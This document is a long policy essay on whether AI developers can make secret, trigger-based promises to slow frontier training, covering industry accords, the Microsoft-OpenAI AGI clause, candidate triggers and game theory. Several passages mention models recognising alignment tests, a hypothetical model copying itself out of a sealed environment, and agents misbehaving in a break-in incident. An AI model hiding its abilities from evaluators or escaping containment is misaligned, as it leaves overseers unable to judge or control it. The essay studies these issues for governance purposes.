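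*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps but promises only the first, which is for each frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. The essay says Anthropic is "unilaterally committing to this step now", so the promise has no trigger. The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and the third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. The essay also says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and that pacing does not mean halting training.

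He also argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. A slowdown agreement on these terms would need a second trigger to release the parties when a Chinese competitor came too close. American developers would have to estimate the gap from outside the Chinese projects.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis committed to even less in their replies. All three approved of a direction, but none stated an act, a date or a condition. Berkowitz's conclusion that "industry moguls vowed to limit themselves" overstates what they said. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official who opposed a slowdown, also saw the gap between words and commitments. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know the talk of slowing down was a bid for favourable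 regulation or an election-season stunt.

Altman added that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, and that it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also put off OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Outsiders cannot see how confident OpenAI's managers are, so if the company lists next year, they will not be able to tell whether it met that condition.

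Two months later, Amodei made his most sweeping conditional statement, in a parenthesis in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In the same sentence he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The trigger is a change of mind among Anthropic's leaders. They would have a great deal to lose, because the company's leaked prospectus, as Basu notes, set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Employees and evaluators could quote the statement back to the company, so I would not call it empty, but an outsider could never show that the condition had been met.

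### The White House Accord

Less than three weeks after the September statements, the companies signed a joint text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Donald Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, published it on 29 September, when he hosted their executives. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which makes the chips on which most developers train their models.

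The six companies agreed to four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. A board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

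Like Italy's promise in 1915 to enter the war within a month, the Accord obliges its signatories to act without waiting for a future event. The nearest thing to a condition is a remark that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the signatories committed themselves regardless. They did not promise to slow down, even if an auditor finds that the controls have failed.

Trump called the Accord, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that it was a start and would not be the only thing the companies ever did. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This clause bears on secret promises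 because it gives the leaders of competing companies an accepted reason to meet, so an outsider who learns of such a meeting can no longer treat it as a sign of anything unusual.

A second joint text, the Dumfries House Principles, followed in December. It sets out ten principles for "responsible development", and its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organisation, drafted the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, traces them to a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland two months earlier. Like the Accord, they are a public statement about how companies should behave in general, and are of little use as a model for a promise that takes effect on a trigger.

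### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The closest documented case in the AI industry to a secret contingent commitment is OpenAI's commercial contract with Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology. OpenAI wanted its nonprofit board, rather than an investor, to control AGI if the company ever built it. The two therefore agreed that Microsoft's rights would cover only pre-AGI technology, and that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI.

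Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Microsoft would not get technology developed after OpenAI's board declared AGI. This trigger was private because the board would see the evidence first and make the decision.

OpenAI described the clause on its website, next to the definition of AGI about "most economically valuable work", but the contract was confidential. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported from documents it had obtained that the companies had agreed on a different definition in 2023. Under that definition, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired reported in June 2025 that the contract contained both tests. The profit test, which the companies called "sufficient AGI", required Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft had also promised not to pursue AGI by itself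 with OpenAI's technology.

For more than a year, anyone who relied on OpenAI's website was watching for only one of the two triggers, a model that could do most jobs. The companies had also agreed on a profit test. Even someone who knew of that test could not have applied it from OpenAI's accounts, because it concerned what a system was capable of earning. Publishing only one trigger hid the terms more effectively than the silence at Yalta did, because people who have read a description of a promise have little reason to suspect that its terms are different.

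The clause became a serious obstacle in 2025, when OpenAI was reorganising itself and needed Microsoft's consent. In October the companies announced a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They did not say who would sit on it. They also reduced what depended on the answer:

| Right or payment | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 |
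|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models and products | Only technology from before AGI | Until 2032, including models built after AGI |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Only technology from before AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Linked to AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI |
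| Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI by itself | Restricted | Allowed |

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but they still did not publish the definition. Two months later they amended the contract again, and the most valuable rights on both sides now depended on dates. OpenAI's payments would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft would keep its licence to the models and products until 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive.

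Nobody declared AGI under the contract, so, like the Reinsurance Treaty, it cannot show whether the parties would have kept their promises. It does show that AI companies will sign a confidential agreement with a private trigger, and that they were uncomfortable enough with this one to replace most of it, partly because "AGI" is so vague. The contract is also very different from a secret promise to slow down, because either company could have sued over a breach, which the chief executives of Alder and Birch could hardly do.

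Amazon's investment in OpenAI seems to have similar terms. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion at once and the other $35 billion when "certain conditions" were met. The announcement did not list the conditions, but The Information reported that they included a stock market listing or the achievement of AGI. If that is right, the promise has a public trigger, the listing, and a private one, AGI, and Altman's decision to delay the listing postponed the public one. However, the report relies on unnamed sources, and the promise is only partly secret because the announcement disclosed the sum and the existence of conditions.

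### A confidential framework for government review

Developers also deal privately with the American government, and the hidden terms directly affect when they release models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release. He signed it without a livestream or public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The order is public, but it includes classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws.

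The framework for carrying out the review was not public. On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they objected to a "confidential process" that gives the federal government priority access to models, and argued that the framework "must be public and should be developed in a transparent manner".

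A developer that has agreed to follow this framework has made a secret contingent commitment in the sense used here. The company has promised the government that when it has a covered model ready for release, it will give officials access first. Outsiders know that the arrangement exists but not its terms. If the classified benchmarks determine which models are covered, outsiders cannot recognise the trigger either, so they might not know whether a release was delayed because the government had asked for more time or because the product was late.

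This case is better evidence than the Microsoft clause that developers can make promises about releasing models and keep them out of public view. But the government is a party to it and, unlike a rival company, can offer protection from legal trouble.

### Private talks between rivals

The companies had already been working together before the September statements. At a mid-September briefing in Washington, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said OpenAI had been cooperating on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays this from Bloomberg. Lehane compared the work to the aviation industry, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades, and said collective safety mattered more than first obtaining an antitrust exemption. "Several weeks" puts the start in August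 or earlier, before Amodei published his essay.

At about the same time, The Information reported that the three companies were privately discussing a new industry-wide safety body. According to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), which summarises that report, the body could set common standards and perhaps checkpoints for developers to pass as their models grew more powerful. Such a checkpoint would be a conditional promise, because a developer whose model reached a certain capability would have to complete certain tests before going further.

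These talks were about possible obligations, and nobody has produced evidence that they led to any. Stalin's talks with Harriman in the autumn of 1944 were similar in that he still declined to fix a date for entering the war against Japan, but he had already promised in general terms to enter it. No report attributes even a general promise to the AI companies.

The proposed body does not seem to have been founded by early December. The companies had instead signed the Accord, which provides for regular meetings. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would, among other things, set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The public evidence suggests that the summer's private contacts led to cooperation on safety and to public texts, and that the question of who must slow down, and when, passed to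 governments.

The earlier cooperation changes how one should read the events of 12 September, when four leaders endorsed the same idea within nine hours, because three of them led companies that were already in private contact. They may have agreed beforehand to support Amodei, or three of them may simply have read a prominent essay and replied to it. Musk replied first, and his company was not among those Lehane named, which makes a prearranged response somewhat less likely.

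There is also some evidence against a hidden slowdown agreement. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the July statement that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development, which would be odd if their companies already had a working arrangement to do so. This evidence is weak, since Robert Kennedy wrote two memoranda denying a deal he had just made. And OpenAI's cooperation with its two main rivals became public because Lehane chose to mention it. If he hadn't, the public would have learned about the talks on a safety body from the leak to The Information, but perhaps not that the companies were already working together.

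## Which events could serve as a trigger

The trigger for the Yalta pledge was Germany's surrender, a public, dated event that nobody could have faked. The Soviet Union, which had to act on the surrender, had little control over it. Stalin could not have hidden it, and could have delayed it only by prolonging his own war in Europe.

The date of Germany's surrender was slightly ambiguous. German commanders signed a surrender at Reims on 7 May 1945, then signed again in Berlin late the next day because the Soviet government objected to the first signing. Some units kept fighting after that. But the Soviet Union had a month-long window for entering the war against Japan, so a difference of a few days did not matter.

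The three leaders named nobody to settle disputes about whether the trigger had occurred, and no dispute arose. Vaguer triggers need an agreed judge, and the choice of judge can determine whether the promise takes effect. The German-Russian protocol of 1887 left the decision to the Russian emperor, who stood to benefit, and the AGI clause at first left it to OpenAI's board.

A good trigger for a promise between AI developers would therefore be public, dated, hard to fake and outside the control of the party that must act. The parties would also have agreed who decides whether it has happened. The table applies these criteria to six candidates.

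| Event | Who sees it first | How a company could hide, delay or stage it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a model | Everyone, on the same day | The rival keeps the model for internal use |
| A model reaches a benchmark score | The developer that runs the test | It keeps the score private, or trains the model on the test questions |
| A training run passes a compute threshold | The developer, and perhaps its cloud provider | It stops just short, or does not publish the figure |
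| A serious incident | The victim, or only the developer if no outsider suffers harm | It says nothing, or calls the incident minor |
| A model fails a dangerous-capability test | The developer or its evaluator | It postpones the test, or tests half-heartedly |
| AI measurably speeds up AI research | The developer | It picks the measure that gives the convenient answer |

### Releases and incidents

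Of the possible triggers, a rival's release is the most like Germany's surrender. If Alder promises to do something when Birch releases a certain kind of model, Alder can neither fake the release nor postpone it. But releases reveal less and less about what companies have built. Kaplan published charts on 4 December 2026 that included three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. None of the three would have triggered a promise tied to release. If Alder and Birch both had to slow down whenever either released a stronger model, each would also have a new reason to keep its best models unreleased.

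Serious incidents become public only when they hurt someone outside the company. Hugging Face could detect the July break-in itself, but when a model misbehaves inside its developer's own network, no outside party is in a position to notice. This is one reason Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents. He also wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which comes close to proposing that one company's accident serve as a trigger for all of them.

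A promise triggered by a serious accident would have to specify whether seriousness depends on the damage or on the agents' behaviour. Amodei says that nobody was hurt in July and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about what a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do within six to twelve months. The July incident would count as a trigger if judged by the agents' behaviour, but not if judged by the damage. Whoever writes the promise would also be describing an accident that they had not yet seen.

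### Training compute

A compute threshold avoids that vagueness. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model, and anyone who has that number can tell whether it passes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Usually only the developer has it, because companies keep their totals secret from competitors.

Outsiders' recent estimates of training compute have been too high. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as adding that many "used considerably less". Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from prices and hardware, replied there by halving his guess for the hardware involved in the Claude Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of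 about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. He also pointed out that Anthropic said only "most", so its strongest models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

The disclosure also shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a rule using only the 10²⁶ threshold would miss some capable models and had not covered the Hugging Face incident. Since June Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. A lower threshold helps for a while, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Nesov guesses that new methods adopted in 2026 gave about a threefold gain. Legislators can lower a threshold publicly in response, but parties to a secret promise would have to keep renegotiating theirs in private, and the company closest to crossing it would gain most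 by stalling.

### Benchmark scores and pretraining loss

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure capability more directly than compute does, but they become less useful as scores approach the maximum. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. If two developers had chosen 95% as their trigger in 2020, their promises would never have taken effect.

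A high score can also overstate what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied code that AI agents had written for a popular software benchmark and reported the results in a short research update in its *Notes* in March 2026. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, and with it something very like a shared trigger. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that this would help competitors.

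*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the key passage in full. It suggests limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (perplexity is another way to express loss). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once OpenAI's measure falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. The proposal has a trigger, an obligation to refrain, and a condition that would end the obligation. It is less clear who would owe what to whom. Pachocki wrote of an industry standard, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes limits that companies could adopt individually.

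Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed three weaknesses in using loss as a limit. First, loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of models acquiring aims their developers did not intend.

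Loss and capability diverge even more over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on the pretraining of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A trigger set at a loss just below GPT-4's could have remained unmet through most of the arrival of reasoning models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress such a trigger would miss, using open-weight models. Among models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov notes that this may not hold for the leading companies' closed models.

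Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of cheating. A model that never predicts the letter Z could still be very capable, but its measured perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would spot that at once, but to catch subtler tricks someone would have to read the training code and data, and honest changes of method could look like tricks. Even comparing two honest companies takes work, since Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per piece. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fix that fairly easily with a shared set of test data. They support the proposal on the whole, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates, but Pachocki did not name one.

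### A speed-up of AI research by AI

Many people who want to slow AI development worry most about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people in charge. Amodei's proposed speed limits are meant to prevent it, and a trigger that detected it directly would be valuable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures.

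Turning those figures into a trigger is harder. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implied that coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers could do. If Alder and Birch had promised to stop training when AI doubled the speed of research, they could have disagreed about whether that had happened, because the answer depends on those assumptions and on whether speeding up individual researchers speeds up research as a whole.

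OpenAI's loss figures raise a similar problem. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. AI doing more of the research could explain the change. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The published curve is therefore not enough to establish whether the trigger has occurred.

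Whether a trigger has been met can also depend on the choice of measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that capabilities had accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, but one of its four measures, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, showed no change. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a related problem because they want to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They ask for a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, and that still works when companies relabel their projects. They concede that no definition can identify exactly which work will improve capabilities, and prefer to count too much work rather than too little. Two companies could adopt that approach in a private agreement, but they would then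 stop more often than necessary.

### Failed tests, pausing schemes and if-then commitments

A failed test for dangerous capabilities is the trigger that researchers have studied most. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
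2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause similar work. The first developer can tell them directly, announce the result publicly, or inform a third party that passes it on.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer.
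5. Developers resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

The third step makes a private trigger visible to all the participants. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a single auditor could test several developers' models and have a contractual right to notify the others. That auditor could also be the agreed judge.

The paper describes four versions of the scheme: voluntary pausing under public pressure, an agreement among developers, contracts with a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. Only the agreement and the contracts with the auditor could be secret. The paper warns that antitrust law is an obstacle.

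Alaga and Schuett do not define what counts as failing or which models are "similar". The threshold for failing should be very high because pausing is so disruptive, but not so high that dangerous models pass. Without a definition of "similar", Birch could accept that Alder's model had failed and still insist that its own was different enough to continue. By default nobody monitors compliance, and the scheme relies on goodwill.

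In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, Holden Karnofsky defines an if-then commitment as a promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will have risk mitigations Y in place, delaying deployment or development if necessary. In his main example, the tripwire X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot do both, it should neither deploy nor keep the model.

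Nobody can test that tripwire directly, because the ideal experiment would have novices build and release a real weapon. Evaluators can give people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive, or quickly test the model with chemistry and biology questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score is inconclusive. Testers can also miss an ability because they prompted the model poorly, or mistake memorised answers for skill. Karnofsky proposes a buffer that requires the safeguards when tests suggest the capability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present.

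Companies adopted much of this. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, describes published frameworks in which developers name dangerous capabilities in advance and tie test results to decisions about development and deployment. But the easy tests have since begun to fail. Companies justify releases partly by showing an upper limit on what a model can do, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that tests that can show this are running out. Once a model passes all the easy tests, a buffer requires the developer to act on the mere possibility of danger, which would give it a strong commercial reason to look for a more reassuring test.

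Models can also recognise tests. In another of the METR notes, from 16 November 2026, three researchers had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. This matters for the letter between Alder and Birch, whose trigger is a model copying itself out of a sealed test environment. A model that recognises the test might not try to escape, and then even its developer would not know that it was able and inclined to.

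### When two observers disagree

Suppose Alder and Birch rewrite their letter so that both can check for the trigger. They will stop training if any model on the market turns out to be able to break out of a sealed environment, and each company tests every new model. Each test detects the ability with probability 0.9 if the model has it and raises a false alarm with probability 0.05 if it doesn't. The two companies' errors are independent.

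If the model has the ability, both companies detect it with probability 0.9 × 0.9, and exactly one does with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1. If the model lacks it, exactly one company raises a false alarm with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95.

| | Both report it | Only one reports it | Neither reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| The model lacks it | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |

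These are good tests, but a split result is weak evidence because it is only about twice as likely when the trigger is real as when it is not. If one new model in ten has the ability, Alder should put the chance of a real trigger at 67% after its own alarm. That chance falls to 17% if Birch then finds nothing, and rises to 97% if Birch confirms the alarm.

The companies could agree in advance on what to do when only one of the two alarms goes off. If one alarm is enough, they will stop for 99% of real triggers, but also for nearly 10% of harmless models. If they require both, they will almost never stop without cause, but they will miss 19% of real triggers.

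The two-alarm rule also invites cheating, because Birch can avoid stopping by falsely claiming that its test found nothing. Alder would have trouble proving that Birch lied. Even an honest Birch would find nothing after 38% of Alder's alarms, usually because Alder's alarm was false.

The two companies' errors are unlikely to be independent, because developers use many of the same tests and a model that recognises one company's test will probably recognise the other's. The companies would then disagree less often, but only because they would more often make the same mistake.

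If the promise were public, the companies could settle a split by asking someone else to test the model. A third independent tester of the same quality would move the chance of a real trigger from 17% to 79% if it raised an alarm, or to 2% if it didn't. With a secret promise, Alder could still hire a tester without saying why it wanted to know. But if the companies disagree about whether a borderline result counts as "breaking out", the tester would have to read the letter to answer, and one more person would know the secret.

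Secrecy also causes trouble inside the companies. Stalin's diplomats did not know about the Yalta promise, but this did not matter because he did not need them to tell him that Germany had surrendered. Alder's chief executive, however, depends on the people who run the tests to learn of a possible trigger. If they do not know about the letter, they may record an ambiguous result as a fault in the test environment and rerun the test, and neither signatory will learn that there was a result to discuss.

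## Whether a promise can bind when nobody outside knows of it

Suppose the trigger in the letter between Alder and Birch has occurred and both chief executives accept this. Nobody else has read the letter, so no journalist, regulator or shareholder will object if one of the companies keeps training. The second premise of the argument from Yalta is that each party gains by keeping the promise, and the third is that secrecy does not weaken the promise. The third premise depends heavily on the second, because outside pressure matters most to a party that would rather not keep its promise.

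### Influencing outsiders and coordinating the parties

People make promises partly to change what outsiders do, which works only if the outsiders know of them. But a promise that nobody else knows of can still coordinate the parties themselves, by letting each plan on what the other will do when the trigger occurs.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) shows why a promise of the first kind must be known to the person it is meant to influence. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But a seller who has not heard of the bet will hold out for more, and the bet then restricts the buyer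 without giving the seller a reason to lower the price.

The same goes for a letter meant to influence a third developer, Cedar. Alder and Birch might promise to slow down in the hope that Cedar would too, but Cedar cannot respond to an offer it has never received. The leaders at Yalta accepted this limit. To keep the Soviet attack a surprise, they gave up whatever pressure an open threat might have put on Japan to surrender.

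Schelling reserves "promise" for a commitment to the other party in a bargain, which is needed whenever the agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. The other party can release whoever made the promise. Alder would therefore break its word to Birch if it dropped the letter alone, but the two chief executives could agree to drop it, and no outsider would know it had existed. They would have most reason to do so if both feared losing to Cedar.

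### When a secret partly leaks

Cedar might hear a rumour about the letter. Game theorists disagree about whether a commitment has any value when outsiders see it imperfectly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in what the second player sees removes the first player's advantage from committing. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example with the payoffs below, listing the leader's payoff first. This report adds the names of the moves.

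| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is firm | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader is soft | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader should be firm. The follower then yields, because yielding gives it 2 and resisting gives it 1, and the leader gets 5. If the leader were soft, the follower would resist and the leader would get 4.

Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is right 99% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader will be firm will treat any report of softness as a mistake and yield anyway. The leader then does better by being soft, for a payoff of 6, so certain firmness cannot be an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone). If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is for the leader to be soft and the follower to resist, which is the same outcome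 as when the leader cannot commit.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that the result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. In Turocy's version there is also an equilibrium in which the leader is firm 99% of the time. After a report of softness, the follower then thinks real softness and a false report equally likely, and yields about half the time. The leader averages 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. An equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the reports are at least 75% accurate.

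Which equilibrium real people would reach is partly an empirical question. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory experiment with four versions of a similar game that differed in signal quality, and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. Evidence from simulated players is less favorable to commitment. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compares several processes by which players might adapt over time, and only one always leads to the commitment outcome. In typical cases the players reach the outcome Bagwell predicted.

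Outsiders may also have to spend money or effort to learn what the parties have promised. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of observing a commitment makes it worthless in many standard games, though its value returns if players are not perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium in one type of contest that preserves the full value of commitment even when the second player must bear a cost to get information.

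I agree with van Damme and Hurkens about promises that outsiders know fairly well. But their reply helps only when the noise is small, so it hardly applies to a well-kept secret. In Turocy's example, the favourable equilibrium disappears when reports are less than 75% accurate, and a report that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. The third premise is therefore false for any promise meant to influence outsiders, and can hold only for promises that coordinate the parties.

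### What the parties gain from secrecy

Surprise was a great advantage against Japan. It would also give Alder and Birch some advantage, because if they published a promise to stop training after a certain event, Cedar would know when to expect no competition.

Secrecy also gives negotiators more room to compromise. Schelling observes that governments often make public statements before talks so that they cannot back down later. If both sides do this, they may reach a stalemate, so they may agree to keep the talks secret. A report on a mediation talk at Tufts University similarly describes early, protected contacts as a way to build trust and widen the range of deals both sides could accept. It warns that if secrecy lasts too long, people at home feel blindsided and may refuse to ratify the result.

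A third benefit is protection from opponents at home. In Kurizaki's model in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), both governments have a domestic audience. A private threat is less credible than a public one, but it can be equally effective because the country that receives it can give way without humiliation. This challenges the common view that leaders must threaten in public to be believed, since only then would backing down hurt them at home. Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the Alaska Boundary Dispute. Among developers, Birch might get further by privately telling Alder to fix a dangerous fault or face a complaint to the government than by making the same threat on television.

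Yarhi-Milo argues that the threat of exposure makes a private assurance credible. If a leader secretly reassures an enemy despite strong opposition at home, the enemy can punish a breach by publishing the assurance, and both sides know this. Yarhi-Milo tests the idea on Nixon's secret assurances to China in 1972 and on the Israeli-Palestinian talks that produced the Oslo I Accord in 1993. On this theory, the letter that Robert Kennedy handed back to Dobrynin in 1962 would have made the American promise about the Jupiters more credible because it could have ruined him.

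The theory fits the letter between Alder and Birch less well. Alder's chief executive might fear how investors would react to a promise to stop, but Birch's chief executive signed the same letter and has investors too, so Birch could not expose Alder without exposing itself. A letter that Alder alone signed and Birch kept would give Birch leverage, but it would leave Birch free to go on training.

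The broadest defence of secrecy comes from Deeks (2017), in *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*. The United States makes about a dozen legally binding secret agreements a year, by her count, and probably many more that are only politically binding. She lists five reasons for keeping them secret:

- The agreement contains properly classified information.
- The parties will discuss a subject such as nuclear weapons frankly only if nobody else is listening.
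- One of the parties would look weak, or less than sovereign, if the agreement came out.
- The governments doubt that their publics would support it.
- It may be illegal.

Only the last two trouble her. She finds that most of the American agreements that have become public are consistent with the United Nations Charter. She concedes that worse ones may still be secret, and that governments may avoid putting plans to break the law into an agreement because a partner could leak it.

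One of Deeks's examples also shows how parties can enforce a secret promise without outside help. In 2013 and 2014 Qatar secretly agreed with its Gulf neighbours to limit its support for hostile groups in their countries. The neighbours could tell without public scrutiny that Qatar had not complied, and she thinks the breach may have contributed to its later disputes with them.

Developers' reasons for secrecy are mixed when judged by Deeks's list. Two companies could have a good reason to hide the details of a security flaw, and they might speak more frankly about their unreleased models in private. But they would probably keep an agreement to slow down secret mainly because they doubted it was legal and worried about what investors would say, which are the sorts of reasons Deeks finds troubling.

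### What secrecy costs

The opposing tradition goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. The letter between Alder and Birch might pass that test, since many people would welcome a promise to stop after a model escaped. Woodrow Wilson went further in the first of his Fourteen Points, which Deeks quotes. He called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" and an end to private understandings between nations, whatever their content.

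The simplest practical argument on Wilson's side is about reputation. Schelling calls pledging one's reputation a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one, but it works only if people know both what was said and what happened. A party to a secret promise can pledge its reputation only with its partner. It is uncertain how much developers lose by this, because the public has not been very effective at enforcing promises so far. Anthropic, for example, publicly dropped its promise to pause and kept most of its reputation for caution.

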